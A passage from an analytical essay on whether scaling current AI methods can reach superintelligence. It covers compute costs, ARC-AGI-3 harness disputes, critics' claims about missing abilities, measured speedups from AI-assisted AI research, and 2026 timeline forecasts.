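Reinforcement learning offers another way around the shortage. A model produces its own training material when it tries to solve problems whose answers can be checked, and the check keeps bad attempts from being rewarded. This works for mathematics and programming, where companies can create huge numbers of problems, but much less well for diplomacy or management, where it may take years to find out whether an answer was right. Running out of text would therefore probably make AI's progress more uneven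 across fields before stopping it.

### Money and chips

Suppose a training run costs $1 billion. At constant prices, halving the model's reducible loss would cost about $50 billion to $90 billion, and halving it again would cost $2.4 trillion to $8.3 trillion. Cheaper chips would lower those figures, but a company still could not afford many more halvings. Electricity would also become a constraint, though the company would probably run out of money for computing equipment first.

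Compute is already scarce. Brockman said in April that OpenAI did not have enough for its two highest priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. The company had stopped offering video generation partly because of this shortage. Such shortages show strong demand, which helps pay for expansion, but chipmakers and builders still have to deliver the new capacity.

If spending stopped growing and compute rose only as fast as chips improved, say by 40% a year, halving the reducible loss would take about 12 or 13 years instead of less than three. Scaling would still bring progress, but too slowly to justify a forecast of superintelligence within a few years on its own.

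Kaplan thinks better methods could make up the difference. As AI makes researchers more productive, he expects that a company might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run. It would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If he is right, the cost of ever-larger training runs need not stop AI from reaching superintelligence, but research would have to produce most of the progress that the original argument expected from scaling.

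## Abilities that current systems are said to lack

People who think scaling will fall short usually point to something AI still cannot do. Their arguments share a form:

1. Superintelligence requires a certain ability.
2. Current systems lack that ability.
3. More compute, data or engineering will not supply it.

If all three premises are true, superintelligence needs a new idea. Most public argument is about what current systems lack, because failures are easy to demonstrate. But a failure only shows what today's systems cannot do. The conclusion depends on the claim that extending current methods won't help, which is much harder to establish.

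Similar-looking failures can have very different remedies, and low scores alone don't show which ones need an invention. Language models used to be poor at competition mathematics, and a new idea, training them to reason, fixed this. In spring 2026 leading models scored under 1% on a set of simple puzzle games. By September a newer model scored almost 100%, and part of the gain came from letting it remember its earlier thinking.

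A critic could support the claim by showing that test scores stay flat as compute grows, or by explaining why the method cannot produce the ability. For example, a program that looks only at the previous word cannot use information from earlier words.

### Learning from few examples

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, thinks current AI is bad at learning new tasks from only a few demonstrations or attempts. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He compared a model to a student who does well at competitive programming after 10,000 hours of practice, and said a student who also did well after 100 hours would probably have the better career.

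The usual reply is that people don't start from nothing either, because evolution prepared their brains. Sutskever accepted this for sight and movement but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have shaped. He suspected that people have a better way of learning than current systems do. He later added that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing.

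A language model learns from far more words than a person does, if all its training data is counted. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for 20 years takes in about 220 million words. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly a trillion words, which is nearly 5,000 times as many. But superintelligence may not require closing that gap, because the text already exists and a company can train a model once and then copy it freely. Learning from few examples matters most where examples are scarce, as with a new disease or an unfamiliar job. In those cases, it is fairer to compare a trained model with an educated adult.

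The best-known tests of this kind come from François Chollet, an AI researcher who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation. Each puzzle in the first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 competing teams solved 24% of ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on a different restricted set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to *Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize, 2026). Current models may lack other abilities, but they can now infer a rule from a few coloured grids.

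### The dispute over ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. A player sees a 64 by 64 grid in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions, but is not told the rules or the goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The player has to work out by experiment what the objects are, what each action does and what counts as winning.

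A player's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions it needs compared with people seeing the game for the first time. To set the standard, the ARC Prize Foundation tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. The original standard was the second-best human result, but the foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put that result out of reach.

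The scoring can also make steady progress look sudden. In *momom2's shortform*, a forum commenter objects that the score penalises wasted actions quadratically. A player who needs twice as many actions as the human standard gets a quarter of the credit, not half. A model that improves from needing four times as many actions as the human standard to needing twice as many would go from about 6% to 25%, and matching the standard would then take it to 100%.

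Scores rose very quickly in 2026:

| When | Model | Set-up | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | Standard | Semi-private | 0.4% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Reasoning kept, old messages summarised | Public | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | Semi-private | 30.2% |
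| July | Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | Schema | Public | 99.0% |
| August | Claude Opus 5 | Nvidia's AVO | Public | 100% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Reasoning kept, old messages summarised | Semi-private | 99.9% |

The set-up in the table is the harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result to the standard harness. This harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again before its next move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record of play passed 175,000 characters.

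OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with a summary, a process it calls compaction. The score on the public games nearly tripled, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on these games.

Other teams built more around the model. Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. Their 99% score is somewhat flattering because they replayed any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model and kept the better result. NVIDIA (2026) describes AVO, a system that combines a lasting memory with a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. The company compares AVO's perfect score on the public games with a 30% baseline for Opus 5, but that baseline appears to come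 from the semi-private games.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet ruled out harnesses that people build for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that every customer can use. He acknowledged that differences between companies' settings create "a potential parity issue", but considered this tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost.

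When OpenAI released Astra in September, the foundation therefore ran it both ways. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is partly right. The same model played the same games in both runs, so the harness explains the rise from 62.7% to 99.9%. But with similar settings, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 38.3% on the public games, which seem to be easier, since Sol did better on them than on the semi-private set. The newer model must account for much of the remaining improvement.

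ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also shows that preserving Astra's earlier reasoning helped it more than giving it more compute per move. In the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning effort testers allowed. With its earlier reasoning preserved, it scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting. The best run with preserved reasoning cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

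This hardly counts as a research breakthrough. The two settings produced a large gain that extra thinking time did not match, but OpenAI already used both in ChatGPT and Codex, so turning them on removed a handicap. Schema and AVO are more inventive, but programs that test their own predictions and systems that keep notes are old ideas in computing. Several teams also reached very high scores within weeks of one another, which suggests that the remedy was not hard to find. Proponents of the missing-ability argument say this kind of engineering will not be enough, but it was enough for these games.

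If a good harness counts as a new idea, the claim that superintelligence needs new ideas is easier to defend but much less interesting, because AI companies have ideas of this kind every month.

Before the launch, the foundation expected AI to need many more actions than people, even in games it could finish. It changed its mind after Astra, with its reasoning preserved, used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation called this a "material milestone", but the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and are far simpler than most of what people learn.

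So Sutskever's claim holds only in a narrower form. Astra can learn a small, unfamiliar game as efficiently as an ordinary adult, but this doesn't show that it can learn an unfamiliar profession as efficiently. Companies may also have trained their models on similar games. Keeping the test games secret prevents models from memorising them, but a company can still write thousands of its own for training.

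### Learning that lasts

A model can remember a game until it ends without becoming a better player. Current language models generally stop changing when training ends, so without saved notes they start again from the same point. By contrast, a person who starts a new job learns the routines, the customers and the common mistakes, and is usually much better at it after six months.

OpenAI's settings do not overcome this. Its test allowed Sol to keep 175,000 tokens, or about 130,000 words, in its context. Someone who reads and hears 30,000 words a day would take in that many in less than five days. Beyond that limit, the model has to rely on summaries, which leave out details whose importance may not become clear until much later.

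A good test would have an AI agent do one job for six months, then compare it with a fresh copy that had only the written instructions. Giving another fresh copy the experienced agent's notes would show how much of the experience can be passed on in notes. ARC-AGI-3 measures learning within a game, so it doesn't test this. Nvidia's AVO comes a little closer. Nvidia reports that the same agent explored more than 500 ways of speeding up a program for graphics chips, kept 40 versions, and outperformed a leading alternative by up to 10.5%. So memory outside the model can sustain a long project, but it is unclear whether the agent would start its next project with better judgement.

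An alternative is to keep training the model on its own experience. Researchers know how to do this, but it often makes the model worse at things it could already do, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old material into the new training reduces the problem but makes training more expensive. A company also has to decide which experiences the model should learn from, since a deployed model will encounter many errors and deliberate attempts to mislead it.

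The best reply to the critics is that the system as a whole can learn even if each model does not. A company can collect what its agents did, select the successes and include them in the next model's training. This is slower than a person's learning, but every copy of the new model benefits at once, and no human profession can pass on experience that way. If a million copies each discovered one useful thing, the next version might learn all million.

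This reply works best where success is easy to recognise, and less well in jobs where the important knowledge is private, local or out of date within a month. The jobs in Altman's test for superintelligence involve a lot of such knowledge. Sutskever goes further, describing superintelligence as a system that could learn any job rather than one that already knows them all. By that definition, lasting learning is essential, and both better notes and a new training method are plausible ways to get it. Results from 2026 have done less to settle the argument over this ability than over any other that critics name.

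### Predicting the physical world

Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs, which has $1.03 billion to spend on an alternative to language models, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). He wants to build AI around a world model, which predicts how an imagined action would change the present state of the world. A system with a good world model could compare several actions before trying any of them.

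LeCun argued in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that language is the easy part. He said that no robot can do what an untrained 10-year-old can, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, though a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, quotes him as seeing "a huge gap to fill" between understanding language and understanding the real world. He thinks predicting the next word works well for code and mathematics because those sequences are predictable, while most of what happens in the world is not.

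LeCun's comparison between AI and a teenager learning to drive is a little unfair, because the teenager has spent more than 15 years watching things move before the first lesson. And driverless taxis already carry passengers, though only in places and conditions their operators have approved. But LeCun could reply that he wants AI to get that experience by watching the world, and that text is a poor substitute.

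AMI Labs uses a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns an observation such as a video frame into a list of numbers that describes its important features. Another, the predictor, takes that list and an action and estimates the list for the next observation. Training brings the estimate closer to the list the encoder produces for the actual next observation. If the encoder gave every observation the same list, prediction would be trivial, so training also has to keep the lists different from one another.

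The advantage is that the system does not have to predict every detail. To drive past a tree, it has to predict that the tree will stay where it is, but not how each leaf will move. To plan, it can try many sequences of actions in the predictor and choose the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal.

A convincing test would be to send a robot into an unfamiliar home and give it ordinary chores. The results LeCun's colleagues cite are modest. *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다* (김, 2026) reports that in a talk on 14 October, Quentin Garrido, a researcher at AMI Labs, described a study in which robots succeeded at 70% of their tasks. If a chore took ten such tasks and any failure ruined it, a robot would complete it only about 3% of the time. Garrido proposed combining world models with vision-language-action models, which quickly turn camera images and instructions into movements and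 usually build on language models. Even LeCun's laboratory may therefore add to the current approach rather than replace it.

The best reply to LeCun comes from results on ARC-AGI-3. In the foundation's tests, Astra described each game as a set of logical rules and used them to plan. In a separate set-up where it could run code, it wrote one program to model the patrols of guards in a maze and another to check its predictions against what it saw. Schema has models do much the same. These systems predict the consequences of imagined actions, which is what LeCun says a system must do. A language model can therefore produce a world model when the world is simple enough.

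A kitchen is too complex for anyone to write its rules as a short program. Each ARC-AGI-3 screen has only 4,096 cells, and the same action in the same state always has the same effect. In a kitchen, an ordinary high-definition camera records about two million pixels 30 times a second, much of the room is out of view, and a wet glass may slip. LeCun's explanation of why text prediction struggles in such settings is better than most arguments of this kind, because he identifies something about the method and not just a low score. But companies also train models on video and robot data, and he doesn't show that doing so on a larger scale would fail.

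Superintelligence may not need this ability either, if its definition excludes physical tasks. A system without the ability would be at a disadvantage in experimental science, although people could do the laboratory work by following its instructions.

LeCun still expects the next breakthrough to come from world models, not larger language models, according to Jo (2026) in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*. But he now makes a large exception for mathematics and software development when he says that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, as 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

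### Original ideas

That exception matters because critics have long doubted that language models could have any original ideas. An idea counts as original here if it solves a problem that experts had tried and failed to solve. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it discovers general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915. This demanding test would be hard to run fairly, because far less text survives from before 1912 than today's models learn from.

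Open problems in mathematics are a more practical test, because their solutions can't already be in the training text and a computer can check the proof. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that is closely tied to how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, writes that the proof took 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in that language. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs.

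The computer scientist Scott Aaronson titled his post that day *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), making fun of a 2021 dismissal of language models as programs that stitch together patterns from their training text. That description is hard to maintain if it implies that language models cannot help to produce anything new.

Gary Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but did not revise his view of AGI. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, gives three main reasons. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the work for months. The proof depended on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had spent years writing. Few other fields have anything like Lean's automatic checking, so the method may not carry over to medicine or business.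 He compared the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which led to little else.

Alpöge's involvement makes it hard to tell which ideas were Claude's. The Navier–Stokes agents had much less guidance, so their proof is better evidence of what AI can find by itself. The comparison with Deep Blue is weak because Deep Blue only played chess, while companies use Claude to write software and do many other jobs.

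Marcus also wrote that the proof was "hardly elegant" and that he had heard of no new techniques in it. He was relying partly on a page count that Alpöge had meant as a joke, as Le Fil IA's *« C’était une blague »* (2026) explains. Alpöge did admit, though, that his code was full of rubbish. Within a week, Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026). A proof checker can establish only that the proof is correct, but the shorter version gives mathematicians a much better chance of finding out whether it contains a new concept.

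Eliezer Yudkowsky drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that the methods should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). He argued that one could suspect from earlier results that AI had solved only the famous problems that happened to suit it. But for decades beforehand, people had named the Riemann hypothesis as the problem to watch.

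Marcus and Yudkowsky both think that reliable checking made the proof possible, but they disagree about how much else can be checked. Software and chip designs can be checked at least in part, and so can some improvements to AI itself. Existing methods have produced original ideas in areas where checking is easy. Nobody has shown that they can do so where checking is slow or impossible, as with a cancer treatment or a peace treaty, and nobody has convincingly explained why they never will.

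### What researchers expected

The most widely quoted evidence of expert opinion is a survey in a March 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. The survey had 475 respondents, most of them academics, and 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

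That is a clear majority, but a respondent who expected AGI to come from larger models with better memory could reasonably have given either answer, depending on what counts as a current approach. The question was also about AGI, not superintelligence, and respondents were not asked whether the missing part would be one breakthrough or many small improvements. Most importantly, they answered before 2026, when a model learned unfamiliar games as efficiently as people and AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

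At an Axios event in December 2025, Hassabis said he suspected that AGI would need one or two more breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer. He still wanted companies to push scaling as far as possible, and said it might be enough. Marcus wrote a few months later that Hassabis, Sutskever and LeCun were no longer "on board" with pure scaling, but this merged three different opinions. Unlike Hassabis, LeCun wants to build on a different foundation, while Sutskever expects scaling to keep working but to leave something out.

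Expert expectations have proved unreliable. Yudkowsky noted that a week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2035.

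## Whether AI can find the missing ideas itself

AI systems already do part of the work of AI research. If they become good enough at it, they could themselves find the breakthrough that superintelligence may need. The need for a breakthrough might then delay superintelligence, but it would not prevent it.

This argument holds only if AI can do most of the work of research, including deciding what to try, and if more research labour speeds up progress even when compute for experiments is scarce. AI must also get better at finding ideas at least as fast as they become harder to find, and the missing idea must be of a kind AI can find. A more modest version requires only that AI let people test many more of their own ideas, which should help them find the missing one sooner.

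### The research loop

A researcher has an idea, writes code to test it, runs an experiment, and analyses the result to decide what to try next. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, is the most detailed public account of AI's part in this process.

Agents contribute most at the coding stage. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category of their output in January, and it has grown since. They also do more to keep experiments running, by watching training runs and fixing problems with internal software. Some OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments were stuck, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Axios reported that Astra was the first model whose training OpenAI supervised with significant help from other models. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although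 OpenAI's compute had also grown, so agents don't account for the whole increase.

People still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. High-level planning makes up a very small share of the agents' output, but this measure understates the role of ideas, since proposing a new training method may take a paragraph while the code to test it takes thousands of lines. By November, OpenAI was saying that its coding tool Codex had contributed to insights about pretraining, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026).

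In mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Before June the agents had run for less time than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. If five agents try the same task and four fail, the figure includes the time of all five.

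### The automated research intern

In October 2025 Altman set goals for OpenAI to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and a more capable automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the first goal.

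OpenAI had released Astra three days earlier but did not say that Astra was the intern. OpenAI's published success rates cover January to July, so they don't show what Astra added after its release.

The claim is plausible because the definition is undemanding. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The definition allows that much help, since the intern works "under human direction", but it also includes longer tasks that last a few days. Huxiu also reports that agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. An intern that needs help with about half of those tasks can still be very useful if its failures are easy to spot. Finding a missing idea is closer to the job OpenAI has set for March 2028 than to the intern's work.

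### Measured speedups

Speedups are easiest to measure when AI improves a program that a computer can time. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes and tests many versions of a program, had made an important part of the training code for its Gemini models 23% faster. Total training time fell by only 1%, because the rest of the work took as long as before. Nvidia's agent AVO beat a leading program for graphics chips by up to 10.5%. The 1% and 10.5% gains are smaller than the 1.2x improvements AI companies often find, and far short of tenfold.

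The best evidence about a whole company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

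METR's main measure was Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The result depends on how METR analysed the scores. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain.

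Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company's private estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

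Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers METR's conclusion somewhat more credible because its team had not expected much acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who studies the subject, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The case for a lasting acceleration relies on unreleased models. Mowshowitz concedes that, judging by public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

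The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, used METR's findings to estimate how much AI itself was contributing. In November, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) concluded that progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Simple arithmetic gives about the same figure. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.72.

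The estimate depends on the accuracy of METR's two numbers. If the overall speedup was 1.4, as METR found when it included other companies' models, AI's contribution by the same calculation would be 1.32, barely above what Greenblatt had expected.

### When self-improvement speeds up

A speedup of 1.7 does not show that AI research will keep accelerating, because the remaining ideas may be harder to find even as better AI does more research. Economists describe this balance with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Software efficiency here means how much AI ability a company gets from a fixed amount of compute, so if it doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI research.

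Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips stays fixed, and r is 1.5. Suppose also that the AI researchers take 12 months to double the total research ever done. Efficiency rises by a factor of 2^1.5, or 2.8. The next doubling requires twice as much work, but the researchers now work 2.8 times as fast, so it takes 8.5 months. The following two doublings take 6 and 4.2 months. Progress speeds up until the researchers approach some limit on how efficient software can be.

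If r is 0.5, the first doubling raises efficiency by only 1.4 times. The next doubling again requires twice as much work, so it takes 17 months, and the two after that take 24 and 34 months. AI keeps improving, but it contributes less and less to progress. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes 12 months.

A low r would not necessarily stop AI from finding a missing idea. Four doublings, which increase the total amount of research 16-fold, take a little over seven years in the slow case and about two and a half years in the fast case. If that much research would be enough to find the idea, r determines only when AI finds it.

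Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 in 2025, with a middle value of 1.2. Researchers at Epoch AI had earlier estimated about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish.

The range is wide partly because researchers disagree about how fast efficiency has improved. If cumulative research effort had doubled every year, r would be about 0.65 using Patel and Han's estimate that efficiency rises 1.57-fold a year, about 1.5 using Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.8-fold, and 3.3 using Anson Ho's later guess of tenfold. The future value of r could also be lower than any past average if researchers have already found the easiest ideas.

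### Whether experiments need too much compute

The calculation above treats research as something AI can do just by thinking. In practice, someone has to train models to find out whether an idea works. If a company has a million AI researchers but can run only a thousand experiments a day, most of the researchers will be waiting for results.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula of Greenblatt's to describe this:

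progress = (labour)^0.55 × (compute for research)^0.45

Ten times as much labour with the same compute would make progress 3.5 times as fast. By the same formula, speeding up research 1.7-fold with compute unchanged would take 2.6 times as much effective labour, so it is more impressive than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

Limited compute can make progress slow down when it would otherwise accelerate. In the example with r at 1.5, the AI researchers became 2.8 times as productive after the first doubling. If their compute stays fixed, under the formula research becomes only 1.8 times as fast. The next doubling requires twice as much work, so it takes about 13.5 months instead of 8.5. For progress to accelerate with fixed compute, r would have to be above 1.8.

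But better software can also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a new method trains an equally good model with half the compute, researchers can run twice as many experiments of that kind. When this applies to every experiment, labour and effective compute grow together, and r again only has to exceed 1. This saving doesn't help if researchers must test each idea on a model as large as the newest ones, because companies keep making those larger.

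The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested both possibilities in 2025 with data from four AI companies. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A value well above 1 means extra labour can largely replace missing compute, and a value near zero means extra labour is almost useless without more compute. Their basic model gave 2.58. When they assumed that useful experiments must grow with the largest models, they got roughly zero. So the same data support either side, depending on how much researchers can learn from small experiments.

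Evidence from inside AI companies is also mixed. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other obstacles shrink.

Tadepalli argues that extra compute has caused much of the speedup credited to AI. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. For example, if AI doubled effective labour and Anthropic doubled research compute to match, research would go twice as fast under the formula, with labour contributing a factor of 1.46 and compute a factor of 1.37. Accounting for this extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%, rather than at 80%. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not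 explain the speedup, but that may not rule out an effect from compute used for experiments.

This is a good reason to doubt that AI alone has made research 1.7 times as fast, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI will find the missing ideas, because companies are still adding compute quickly. Tadepalli's account supports the case that AI will find them in one respect, since more productive researchers make additional compute more valuable. The objection becomes much stronger if companies run short of money or chips.

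Other human work can hold up research too. Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to infer how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers from how much more code they produce. A reply to his analysis describes an extreme case in which researchers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and every piece of code requires a fixed amount of that work. Even instant coding could then at most double their output. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' time.

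### Small improvements and new paradigms

AI might greatly speed up research and still miss the one idea that matters. Agents can try thousands of variations on a program and keep the fastest, but a new paradigm changes what researchers are trying to improve. Someone who spent 2016 improving recurrent networks could have made many useful discoveries without thinking to remove the recurrence.

The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs are strong evidence against the claim that AI can make only small improvements. Huxiu reports that after the Riemann proof, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, argued that superintelligence was coming and that AI's remaining gaps were in practical knowledge of particular fields, data pipelines and experiments, without listing a missing paradigm among them.

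But an AI can solve a famous problem without inventing a new way to think about it. The Navier–Stokes agents built on an existing strategy, and it is unclear whether the Riemann proof contains a new technique. Mathematicians had also stated both problems precisely long before AI worked on them, whereas nobody has stated as clearly what idea AI is missing, if any.

However, the breakthroughs that produced today's AI built on existing methods. Attention existed before the transformer, and reinforcement learning existed long before anyone used it to train reasoning models. In both cases, researchers used a known method in a new way and showed that it worked much better than expected. Extending Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's strategy to a smooth force was similar work. If the next breakthrough in AI is also a new use of known methods, AI's record in mathematics is good evidence that it could find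 that breakthrough.

Testing such an idea would still be harder than checking a proof. A computer can verify a Lean proof, but an idea about AI may fail in a small experiment and succeed in a large one. If researchers had tried to train a much weaker model to reason, for example, they would have seen almost no benefit and might have dropped the idea. AI systems doing research with little compute could make the same mistake.

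Some ideas would also take a long time to test. To find out whether a new method lets an AI system learn a job over six months, researchers might have to wait six months, however fast their AI agents work. They could speed up a simulated job, but then they would have to show that success in the simulation carries over to a real job.

AI looks well suited to finding a breakthrough that small, quick experiments can reveal. Nobody has yet shown that it can find one that requires huge training runs or long real-world trials. Even so, AI may be better than people at guessing which expensive experiments are worth running, and AI companies have started to measure this ability, which they call research taste.

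### Forecasts made in November 2026

OpenAI's Pachocki made the most directly relevant forecast. After describing AI's results in mathematics, he wrote that "we could conceivably see a similar avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, according to overfeed.news. He gave no probability, and "conceivably" commits him to very little. OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling sharply when he wrote this, though the fall may partly reflect delayed progress.

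The AI Futures Project made more definite forecasts on 10 November. Lifland and colleagues all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, if companies do not deliberately slow down. By their rough definition, a company with such AI would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if the humans were the best in the world. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would be close to level 5 on Google DeepMind's scale.

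They used several methods to date the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in models' research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much researchers say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speedup per point of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
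| Use Davidson's simple model of software improving itself | Some time in 2027, if the process accelerates |
| Fit the group's full model to a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that the estimate based on what researchers say tracks the speedup from AI minus one, since a speedup of 1 means that AI has no effect. As that quantity doubles, a speedup of 1.5 becomes 2, then 3, then 5. The forecast depends on how long each doubling takes and on how large a speedup would amount to replacing human researchers.

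The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Several use data from Anthropic, and METR's assessment influenced Lifland and colleagues more than any other evidence. If AI's contribution was 1.3 rather than 1.7, much of the case for shortening the forecasts would disappear. Another problem is that less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the full model implied less than a 4% chance of a 1.7 speedup by November. Lifland and colleagues examined possible reasons for the mismatch but reached no strong conclusion, and they still used the model after keeping only the runs that matched the new figure.

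The AI Futures Project has also revised its forecasts in both directions within a year. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In August 2026, the group's most optimistic member, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Updating on new evidence is sensible, but changes this large suggest that the next one could be large too.

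Nextgov/FCW reported in November that Sentinel, another forecasting group, also now expected superhuman AI three years earlier than before, in about 2028.

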